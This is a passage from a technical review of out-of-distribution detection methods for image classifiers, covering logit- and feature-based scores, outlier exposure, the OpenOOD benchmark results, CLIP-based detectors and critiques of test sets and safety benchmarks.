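LogitGap scores an input by the average gap between its largest logit and the others, which also appears in the 2017 analysis of ODIN. The logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) therefore both score 2. The LogitGap paper proves that LogitGap accepts no more outliers than the softmax score if the softmax temperature is above 2(K−1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because at very high temperatures the softmax score already depends almost entirely on the average gap.

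The more useful change is to average over only the N highest logits. The lowest logits belong to classes unrelated to the image, and their values overlap heavily between ID and OOD images. To choose N without real outliers, the method simulates outliers by blending the features of at most 100 ID images and adding noise.

### Distances between features

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features before it computes logits. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the last list has 2,048 entries. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. An outlier may get a high logit because it strongly activates a few features of one class, yet its features as a whole may be unlike those of any training image.

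*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the best-known of these detectors, based on the Mahalanobis distance. It computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. An input with features h then has the score

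M(x) = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean, with each deviation scaled by how much the features usually vary within a class. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature, and 25 if it is in the second.

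The original detector repeats the calculation at several layers, after perturbing the input much as ODIN does, and combines the results with a logistic regression. It therefore needs access to the inner layers, statistics from the training data, and validation data to set the weights. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues found that it accepted 54% of outliers, while energy accepted 74%, but they noted that energy needs no such tuning.

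The Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD inputs, as *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports. The proposed fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes it as

RMD_c(x) = MD_c(x) − MD_0(x)

The relative Mahalanobis distance to class c is RMD_c = MD_c − MD_0. MD_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to class c, and MD_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) fitted to the whole training set, ignoring labels. The score is minus the smallest RMD_c over all classes.

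For example, suppose that some features of the cat-and-dog classifier describe the background and others describe the animal. A cat in a strange room has a squared distance of 51 to the cat class, 50 from the background and 1 from the animal. A fox in an ordinary garden has a squared distance of 14 to the dog class, 5 from the background and 9 from the animal. The plain Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks the cat as stranger than the fox. Measured against the whole training set, the cat's distance is still 51, but the fox's is only 7, because its shape is less unusual relative to the spread across both species. Subtracting these distances from the class distances gives relative distances of 0 for the cat and 7 for the fox, so the fox, which belongs to neither class, correctly ranks as stranger.

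Both versions still assume that the features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind the relative distance often fail across datasets, and that correlations are hard to estimate when there are many features. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) find that the length of the feature vector varies strongly in some networks, which violates the Gaussian assumption. They divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction counts, before computing the Mahalanobis distance. This change consistently improved the Mahalanobis detectors across 44 models.

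Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the Gaussian assumption. They store the normalised features of the training images and score an input by its distance to the k-th closest one:

S(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖

Here ĥ is the input's feature vector divided by its length, and ĥ_(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour in the stored set. The features of a "dog" class might form two clusters, one for photographs of faces and one for photographs of whole bodies. The class mean lies between them, where there may be no training images. An input there looks highly familiar under the Mahalanobis distance but gets a low score under the nearest-neighbour distance. However, the nearest-neighbour method has to search a large store of features, and its results can depend on k. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or odd training image is enough to make similar outliers look familiar.

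### Altered activations and hybrid scores

The last layer of a typical classifier computes the logits z = Wh + b, where h is the vector of features, W is a matrix of weights, and b contains a constant for each class. ReAct and ASH change the features (usually called activations in this context) before this step, then compute the energy from the new logits.

ReAct caps each activation at a limit c:

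h′_i = min(h_i, c)

ReAct caps activations at a high percentile of their values on training data. An activation of 10 with a weight of 1 would add 10 to the "dog" logit, but capped at 1.5 it adds only 1.5. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) cites ReAct's finding that outliers often produce abnormally high activations. Capping these activations lowers the logits of outliers and changes those of in-distribution images less. Capping fails when an outlier has ordinary activations, and computing the cap requires data.

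ASH sets the lowest activations of each input to zero and keeps the highest. One version also multiplies the remaining activations by exp(s_1/s_2), where s_1 is the sum of the activations before pruning and s_2 is the sum after it. Earlier experiments by Djurisic showed that a network can still classify well after losing up to 90% of its activations, which suggests that the weak ones carry little useful information. ASH calculates everything from the input, so it works without training data.

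ReAct and ASH both improve detection, although ReAct weakens the strongest activations and ASH keeps or amplifies them. The two ideas are compatible because an outlier can have a few extreme activations as well as many weak ones that add noise. But since both methods work, it is hard to treat either as evidence for a single explanation of how outliers behave. Djurisic and colleagues add that ASH slightly lowers the classifier's accuracy and that neither method had worked well across a diverse set of network designs.

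Their own detector, LTS, leaves the activations alone and scales the logits. It divides the sum of all the activations by the sum of the strongest few per cent, and squares the result:

F(x) = (s_all / s_top)²

LTS then computes the energy from the logits multiplied by the factor, F(x) · z_i, instead of from z_i. If the strongest activations account for half of the total, the factor is 4, and if they account for 80%, it is 1.56. With these factors, two inputs with the same logits of (2, 0, 0) would have negative energies of 8.0 and 3.2, whereas the ordinary energy score would be 2.24 for both. Djurisic and colleagues find that ID images tend to have higher factors. LTS needs no training data, so it can score inputs for the many recent models whose training data is secret. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average share of outliers accepted only slightly, from 12.6% with the best earlier detector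 to 12.1%.

ViM is a hybrid that combines features with logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and measures the length r(x) of the part of an input's features that lies outside them. Features of training images should have little left over, while an outlier may have more. ViM multiplies r(x) by a constant α, which puts it on the same scale as the logits, and treats the result as the logit of an extra "outlier" class. The OOD score is the softmax probability of that class:

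p_outlier = exp(α r(x)) / (Σ_i exp(z_i) + exp(α r(x)))

A higher ViM score means a less familiar input. The score ranks inputs in the same order as α r(x) + E(x), where r(x) is the size of the leftover part of the features and E(x) is the energy. An input gets a high score only if it has low logits or a large leftover part, so a near-OOD image that uses the same features as the training data and gets high logits will score low. ViM also needs training features to find the main directions and set α.

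### Outlier exposure

Training-time methods change the classifier itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start from the observation that unlabelled images and text are plentiful, so a developer can collect outliers and train the classifier to be unconfident on them. For a classifier that uses the MSP, they minimise

average over ID examples of −log p(correct class) + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_c log p(c)

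The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's output on an outlier, and it is lowest when every class gets the same probability. With three classes, the second term is 1.57 for an output of (0.787, 0.107, 0.107) and 1.10 for an even split. The weight λ controls the trade-off between the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, so that the effect on accuracy was negligible.

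"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" briefly fine-tuned trained networks with an added loss on outlier examples. These outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, scraped from the web; ImageNet-22K, with about 22,000 classes; and WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The tests used outliers from other datasets.

| ID data | Outliers in training | AUROC, MSP | AUROC after outlier exposure |
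|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 scenes | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | WikiText-2 | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC questions | WikiText-2 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST film reviews | WikiText-2 | 61.6% | 89.3% |

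The gains are far larger than those from most changes of score. Training with 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as using the whole collection, and the variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to ten classes from CIFAR-100, its average AUPR was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and adding more barely helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed only to CIFAR-10 hardly improved on the baseline.

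The outliers also have to be hard to tell apart from ID data by superficial cues. If all the outlier sentences contained stray formatting marks, the network could reduce its loss by detecting those marks, without learning anything about unfamiliar topics. In the text experiments, making the Wikipedia sentences more like the ID data improved detection considerably. However, concentrating on the hardest outliers made the detector slightly worse at recognising noise.

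Outlier exposure also helped models that estimate the probability density of images directly, though these estimates do not easily replace the scores described earlier. PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, which gave an AUROC of 16%. Training it to assign lower density to outliers raised the AUROC to 76%.

An alternative is to add a "none of the above" class and label the outliers with it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this detected outliers less well than an ordinary classifier with uniform targets.

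### When outlier exposure becomes trivial

The results don't measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar classes if the training and test outliers share classes. Suppose the developer of the cat-and-dog classifier uses photographs of foxes as training outliers, and then tests it on other photographs of foxes. The classifier has learned from examples to separate foxes from cats and dogs, which is ordinary supervised classification. It could get a perfect AUROC on this test and still label an airplane a dog with high confidence. Removing duplicate photographs doesn't solve the problem, because foxes would still be a familiar class.

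Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training and test outliers shared categories in the first version of OpenOOD. In OpenOOD v1.5 they require the two sets to have no categories in common. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, for example, they supply 800 other ImageNet classes as training outliers and test on different datasets. For the full 1,000-class version they supply no training outliers.

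As a precaution, Hendrycks and colleagues in 2018 removed CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K, and they didn't tune their method on the test outliers. But such broad web collections probably still contain many of the kinds of object and scene in the test sets, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar images. The house-number classifier provides better evidence of generalisation. Its training outliers were natural photographs, but its AUROC on a set of icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%, although the high starting score left little room for improvement.

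### Energy margins, synthetic outliers and LogitNorm

The outlier-exposure loss depends only on probabilities, so it can't distinguish an outlier with logits (2, 0, 0) from one with (12, 10, 10). Liu and colleagues replace its second term with a penalty on the energy:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" fine-tunes a classifier to push the energy of ID inputs below a limit m_in and the energy of outliers above a higher limit m_out. The paper's ranges for the two limits appear to be swapped, since they put m_out below m_in. The average share of outliers accepted as ID was 3.3% on CIFAR-10, against 8.5% for outlier exposure, and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, against 58.1%. The 8.5% isn't comparable with the FPR95 of 9.5% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, because they treat OOD as the positive class.

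Other researchers generate outliers instead of collecting them. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trains a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce artificial images. The GAN produces images near the boundary of the training data, and the classifier learns to have low confidence on them. In a comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The 2017 paper tuned the GAN method for each test set, but Hendrycks and colleagues used its default settings, so their comparison may understate how well it can perform.

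Hendrycks and colleagues tried simpler artificial outliers, made by adding noise to training images. These did worse: the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. A later method, VOS, avoids having to generate convincing images by sampling outliers in feature space. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws artificial feature vectors from the low-probability regions of that Gaussian. VOS needs no collection of outliers, but it relies on the features being roughly Gaussian.

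LogitNorm uses no outliers at all. With the ordinary loss, a network can keep lowering its loss on an image that it already classifies correctly, simply by making the logits larger. Doubling (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0), for example, raises the top probability from 0.79 to 0.96 without changing the relative sizes of the logits. The result is a network that tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs too. LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its length ‖z‖ and a constant τ before computing the training loss:

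loss = −log softmax(z / (τ‖z‖)) for the correct class

Doubling all the logits leaves the LogitNorm loss unchanged, so the network can reduce it only by changing their direction. Adding a constant to every logit does change the loss. With τ = 0.1, logits of (2, 0, 0) become (10, 0, 0) and give a top probability of over 0.999, while (12, 10, 10) become roughly (6.5, 5.4, 5.4) and give 0.60. If the first class is correct, the loss is therefore lower for the vector with the lower maximum logit and the higher energy, whereas the maximum-logit and energy scores treat a high maximum logit and low energy as signs of an in-distribution input. After training, the detector can use the ordinary MSP. Djurisic and colleagues count the extra computation as a major disadvantage of training-time methods, and someone who has only a finished model may be unable to retrain it.

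## The standard image benchmarks and their results

Many of the results reported for these detectors come from test sets that the detectors' developers chose. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in how the papers paired outliers with ID data. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says that some papers report only the datasets on which their method does well. Other papers use tests on which AUROCs already exceed 99%, where a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% means little.

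### From house numbers to ImageNet

Early tests took CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data and often used house numbers from SVHN or scenes from LSUN as outliers. Most of these are far-OOD tests. The ODIN experiments also used versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet shrunk to CIFAR size. Zhang and colleagues exclude those versions because the images contain obvious artefacts, so a detector can flag them without using the content of the scene.

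In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues moved to full-size photographs and hundreds of classes. The MSP of an ImageNet classifier gave AUROCs of 80% on Textures (photographs of surfaces and patterns), 79% on Places365 scenes and 75% on LSUN. Using the maximum logit instead raised these to 87%, 83% and 77%. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the two scores had performed almost identically.

Other outlier sets for ImageNet followed. A 2021 detector called MOS popularised tests on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. By 2022, Yang and colleagues could also use 2,000 images from ImageNet-O, 17,000 from OpenImage-O, and 10,000 sampled from the 713,000 photographs of living things in Species. Each set's creators had filtered out the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

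### How OpenOOD runs a test

Yang and colleagues put 35 methods into one code library and ran them on nine benchmarks: four OOD detection tests, four open-set tests that split a single dataset by class, and one factory-inspection dataset. The near-OOD sets differed from the ID data only by semantic shift, while the far-OOD sets also differed visibly in style. Every method used the same network on a given dataset, such as a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and the researchers tried at most five values for each setting that needed tuning. To save computing time, they ran each method once and left out ImageNet for methods that needed training.

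Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023. On CIFAR-10, the test works as follows:

1. Train a small network, ResNet-18, on the 50,000 training images.
2. Set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 ID test images, along with 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that do not appear among the test outliers.
3. Use these two sets to choose the detector's settings, keeping those with the best AUROC.
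4. Test the detector on the other 9,000 ID images against near-OOD sets (CIFAR-100 and the rest of Tiny ImageNet) and far-OOD sets (MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365).
5. Repeat with three separately trained networks, and report the mean and standard deviation.

The second and third steps prevent designers from tuning a detector on the outliers used to test it, which the ODIN experiments did. The designer's job is still easier than it would be in practice, because the validation outliers come from the same collection as some of the test outliers. The same is true on ImageNet, where the validation outliers come from OpenImage-O, one of the far-OOD test sets.

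Repeated training runs show which differences are too small to matter. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, energy scored 87.58% with a standard deviation of 0.46, and ReAct scored 87.11% with a standard deviation of 0.61, so their order could easily reverse with new runs. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the ImageNet-1K experiments, which mostly use a pretrained network, so a half-point gap there is hard to interpret.

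The choice of outliers can matter more than any of these rules. In the 2022 version, the near-OOD group for ImageNet consisted of Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Version 1.5 puts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the far-OOD group and uses two harder near-OOD sets, SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K) and NINCO (5,879 hand-selected images). The nearest-neighbour method led the 2022 near-OOD ranking with 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for the MSP. On the new near-OOD sets it fell to 71.1%, below the MSP's 76.0%. Both versions used a ResNet-50.

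Outlier exposure's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 instead rose, from 76.4% in 2022 to 94.8% in v1.5. In 2022, Yang and colleagues had used the entire Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, which includes pictures of CIFAR's own classes. This taught the classifier to be unsure about some familiar objects, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary classifier. For v1.5, Zhang and colleagues chose outliers from 597 ImageNet categories that overlap with neither CIFAR nor the test outliers.

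### No single winner

The table gives AUROCs from v1.5, in per cent, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
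| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 74.62 | 91.54 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | 96.00 | not tested | not tested |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is "no single winner". ASH has the best ImageNet-1K figures in the table but scores about 12 points below the MSP on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours and LogitNorm do well on CIFAR-10 but worse than the MSP on near-OOD ImageNet data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that inconsistent evaluation is part of the reason. A researcher who develops a detector on one dataset may never find out how it performs on another.

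The best detector also depends on the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with vision transformers, ASH and ReAct did much worse, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. Most post-hoc detectors were designed around ResNets and similar networks. A detector that ranks first on one network could do worse than the MSP on another.

On ImageNet, detectors have improved on the MSP more for far-OOD data than for near-OOD data. Of the 18 other post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues ran on ImageNet-1K, 14 beat the MSP on far-OOD data but only six did so on near-OOD data. ASH gained 10.5 points over the MSP on far-OOD data and 2.2 points on near-OOD data. Its near-OOD AUROC is 78%, so it still ranks 22% of pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order, compared with 24% for the MSP. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers mostly designed and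 tested their methods on far-OOD sets, which may partly explain the difference.

Methods that change how the network is trained do best on CIFAR. On ImageNet-1K, only two of the seven such methods that use no outlier data beat the MSP on near-OOD data, the better of them by half a point. This comparison may be unfair to these methods, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing ImageNet network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) whenever a method's developers had not released a trained network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more complicated training may need larger models or more time.

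Outlier exposure helps mainly when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. On CIFAR-100 it had the best near-OOD score, 88.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD data it scored 81.4%, behind the nearest-neighbour method, which scored 82.4% without using outliers. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure scored 1.5 points higher than the MSP on near-OOD data and 1.1 points lower on far-OOD data.

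Ordinary data augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its images, also helps. The highest near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K, 82.2%, came from ASH on a network trained with AugMix. AugMix blends several distorted versions of each image and was not designed for OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on incidental features, such as fine-grained patterns, that an outlier might share with a known class.

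### Accepting restyled images

The scores so far measure only how well a detector separates new classes from clean ID images. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which keeps the same outliers but adds covariate-shifted images to the ID side. These come from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity; ImageNet-R, which has drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A good detector should accept a blurred or cartoon dog and still reject an animal that is not in any of the ID classes.

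Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points for most detectors. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which first sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result, 69.7%, again came from combining AugMix with a post-hoc detector, in this case SHE, which compares an input's features with patterns stored from the training data. Most of these detectors evidently react to unfamiliar style as well as unfamiliar content.

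Zhang and colleagues object to this behaviour because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. Rejecting such images also wastes the classifier's ability to handle them. This argument is strongest for images that the classifier labels correctly, but its accuracy was 54% on the enlarged ID set, compared with 76% on ordinary photographs. If a detector rejects a sketch of a dog that the classifier would have labelled a wolf, the full-spectrum test counts the rejection as a mistake, whereas failure detection counts it as a success.

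Liang and colleagues' 2025 paper on LogitGap instead includes a test that treats ImageNet-R as OOD, so a detector scores higher by rejecting images that it should accept under OpenOOD. Fang (2026), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection Across Diverse Scenarios*, argues that most existing methods rest on idealised assumptions that fail in the real world. Fang lists several neglected conditions, including changes of domain, classes of very unequal size, scarce labels and video.

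### CLIP, DINOv2 and multimodal models

The results above come from classifiers trained on the ID images. CLIP can classify without that step by comparing an image with a written prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and using the similarities as logits. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images from the task. It also changes what "OOD" means, because CLIP has learned from a vast collection of images and text that may well include foxes. A fox is then OOD only in the sense that "fox" is missing from the list of class names.

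Zhang and colleagues compared three networks of the same design on ImageNet-1K: an ordinary supervised classifier, zero-shot CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They trained one linear layer on DINOv2's features to produce class logits. CLIP detected far-OOD data much better than the supervised network did, but had no clear advantage on near-OOD data. DINOv2 was better in every detection test and also classified more accurately. Few existing detectors worked with zero-shot CLIP, and the only one designed for it, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies the MSP to CLIP's similarities. Zhang and colleagues expected better detectors to improve CLIP's results.

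Liang and colleagues tested the LogitGap detector on NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data. Its average AUROC was 79.4%, against 77.2% for MCM and 77.0% for the maximum logit. At the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, LogitGap accepted 75% of the outliers and MCM accepted 79%. An operator would hardly notice the difference, because both detectors accept most outliers.

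The number of ID classes affected results much more than the choice of score. With 100 ImageNet classes and the same three outlier datasets, LogitGap reached 91.4% and MCM 90.4%. With ten classes, and 20 similar classes as outliers, both reached about 99%. A near-perfect result for CLIP may therefore reflect a small number of ID classes.

Training CLIP further on a few ID images per class had mixed results. With all 1,000 classes and LogitGap as the score, it did not raise the average AUROC above the zero-shot 79.4%. CoOp, which learns better prompts from examples, averaged 78.4% with four images per class. ID-Like averaged 78.5% with one image per class, but it accepted slightly fewer outliers than zero-shot CLIP (72% versus 75%) at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. With four images per class, ID-Like did worse on both measures. Liang and colleagues think fine-tuning may make CLIP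 overconfident, so that it assigns outliers to known classes.

A newer group of methods asks a language model what the outliers might be. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, use LLaVA, a multimodal language model that accepts images as well as text. For near-OOD detection, they show it a typical image of each ID class and ask for classes that look similar. In one of the examples in their prompt, the suggestions for a husky are a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda. CLIP then compares each test image with both the K real class names and the L suggested ones, using a single softmax over all K + L:

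S(x) = max over real classes of p(class) − 0.25 × max over suggested classes of p(class)

For example, an image with probabilities of 0.5 for "husky" and 0.1 for "grey wolf" scores 0.475. If the two probabilities are swapped, the score falls to −0.025. With the suggested names, CLIP can assign an image that fits none of the real classes to another label, which an ordinary softmax cannot do.

Far-OOD detection needs more steps because LLaVA tends to name things similar to its input image. GPT-4 first lists categories, LLaVA generates names unlike them, and an image generator produces a picture of the least similar one. LLaVA then takes that picture as input and outputs the final names, which are further from the ID classes.

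The gains from this procedure are small. In a near-OOD test that alternates 10-class and 20-class subsets of ImageNet as ID data, its average AUROC was 98.97%, compared with 98.65% for EOE, an earlier method that generates outlier names from text alone, and 98.50% for MCM. In far-OOD tests on four specialised datasets of birds, cars, food and pets, the procedure averaged 99.56%, while the plain maximum logit, which needs no language model, averaged 99.54%. On the bird dataset, random dictionary words worked nearly as well as LLaVA's suggestions, scoring 98.57% against 98.69%.

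ImageNet-1K left more room for improvement, but even in the best of three settings, the average far-OOD AUROC also rose only slightly, from 83.6% with EOE to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues compare these results only with EOE, so the results do not show that invented outlier names help at this scale.

### The leaderboard after 2023

OpenOOD's public leaderboard went online in June 2023 with six rankings: one for each of the two CIFAR datasets, and a standard and a full-spectrum ranking for each of two ImageNet versions. On the leaderboard's front page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), OpenOOD invites researchers to contribute new methods, but the only news item there is the launch. The v1.5 figures are best read as a record of how detectors performed in 2023.

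Papers from 2025 and 2026 only partly follow the protocol. Liang and colleagues use OpenOOD's outlier sets for CIFAR-10 but replace its ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, and on ImageNet they combine NINCO with outlier sets that v1.5 doesn't use. Xu and colleagues use neither of v1.5's near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Their results can't be added to the 2023 rankings or combined into a new one.

The CIFAR-10 comparison by Liang and colleagues is still useful because all its post-hoc detectors run on the same network. LogitGap averaged 90.6% over six outlier sets, and the MSP averaged 89.8%. At the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, LogitGap accepted 35% of outliers, the MSP 37%, energy 48%, ReAct 51% and ODIN 64%. The MSP was still a strong competitor on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets Hendrycks and Gimpel had used when they proposed it nine years earlier.

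### Better detectors or better classifiers?

A score can rise without any improvement in the method for detecting outliers. Zhang and colleagues cite *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that OOD detection often improves with closed-set accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the known classes. This is plausible, because a network that has learned precisely what distinguishes dogs from cats may also respond less strongly to a fox.

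The post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD's results all use the same ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.2%, but their far-OOD AUROCs on ImageNet-1K range from 54% to 96%. ASH's ten-point lead over the MSP therefore can't come from a better classifier.

More accurate networks did not consistently detect outliers better. The two vision transformers classified ImageNet images with about 81% accuracy, five points more than the ResNet-50. Contrary to their expectations, Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for the transformers in detecting outliers, perhaps because the detectors suit ResNets. DINOv2, however, improved both accuracy and detection.

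This question is central to a broader criticism of safety benchmarks. The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. The paper argues that safety research should improve models beyond what ordinary development would deliver. This criticism comes partly from people who built OOD benchmarks, including Hendrycks, a co-author.

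The method combines each language model's scores on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one number. This number is the model's position along the direction in which the models differ most (the first principal component). For chat models, it accounts for 71% of the variation in the scores. The method then ranks the models by this number and by a safety benchmark, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 100% means that more capable models almost always score as safer. For comparison, the capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

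Several safety benchmarks exceeded that figure. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. For a test of sycophancy it was −67%, so more capable models behaved worse. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

For vision, Ren and colleagues describe experiments on adversarial robustness and calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), not OOD detection, with ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. The calibration result is relevant because it depends on the metric. Across image classifiers, the correlation with accuracy was 98.5% for the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, and 15% for a purer measure of calibration error. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can still suit comparisons of calibration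 methods on a single model. By the same reasoning, the objection has little force against OpenOOD's comparison of post-hoc detectors on one network, but more against a comparison between CLIP and a ResNet.

The v1.5 results allow a rough version of the same test. Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy and AUROC on ImageNet-1K for seven ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and six with different kinds of augmentation. The rank correlation between accuracy and near-OOD AUROC is 75% with the MSP and 86% with ASH. For far-OOD AUROC, it is only 32% with the MSP and 4% with ASH. Seven networks are too few for firm conclusions, and their accuracies differ by at most three points. Still, the pattern fits the post-hoc results, in which new scores brought large gains on far-OOD data and small ones on near-OOD data.

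One reply to the safetywashing objection is that some methods improve detection without improving accuracy. In v1.5, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 by almost seven points over the MSP, while the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 95.1% to 94.6%. A weaker reply is that the source of an improvement doesn't matter to an operator, as long as fewer unfamiliar inputs get through. This is reasonable when choosing a product, but Ren and colleagues are concerned with what research adds, and developers will improve their classifiers with or without OOD benchmarks.

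## Faults in the test sets and in the choice of task

An AUROC measures how well a detector finds unfamiliar classes only if the outliers really belong to such classes and have no incidental feature that distinguishes them from the in-distribution data. Several widely used test sets fail one of these conditions. Correcting the test sets changed some of the rankings and reopened the question of whether detectors should look for unfamiliar classes at all.

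### Resizing artefacts

The downsized LSUN and ImageNet images from the ODIN experiments contain artefacts that detectors can use to recognise them as out-of-distribution. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) traced these artefacts to incorrect resizing. They made corrected versions and tested several detectors on both the originals and the corrected images, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

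| Detector (AUROC, %) | LSUN, original | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Rotation and translation prediction | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |

Rotation and translation prediction trains a network to recognise how an image has been turned or shifted, without using class labels. CSI, the paper's own method, also needs no labels here and trains a network to treat rotated copies of an image as different from the original.

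Rotation and translation prediction scored higher than the MSP on the original sets, by two points on LSUN and six on ImageNet, but lower on the corrected sets, by six points on LSUN and one on ImageNet. The MSP came from a classifier trained with labels, so the table doesn't compare the methods on equal terms. But the detectors were the same before and after the correction, so the change in ranking comes from the test images.

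Zhang and colleagues report that PyTorch-OOD, another library for comparing detectors, still included the faulty sets in May 2023.

### Familiar objects among the outliers

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many common things that a photograph of something else often contains one of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD only if no object from an ID class appears in it, even in the background. They looked through 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet and ignored the unclear cases. These are the results for eight of the sets:

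| Outlier set | Images containing an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

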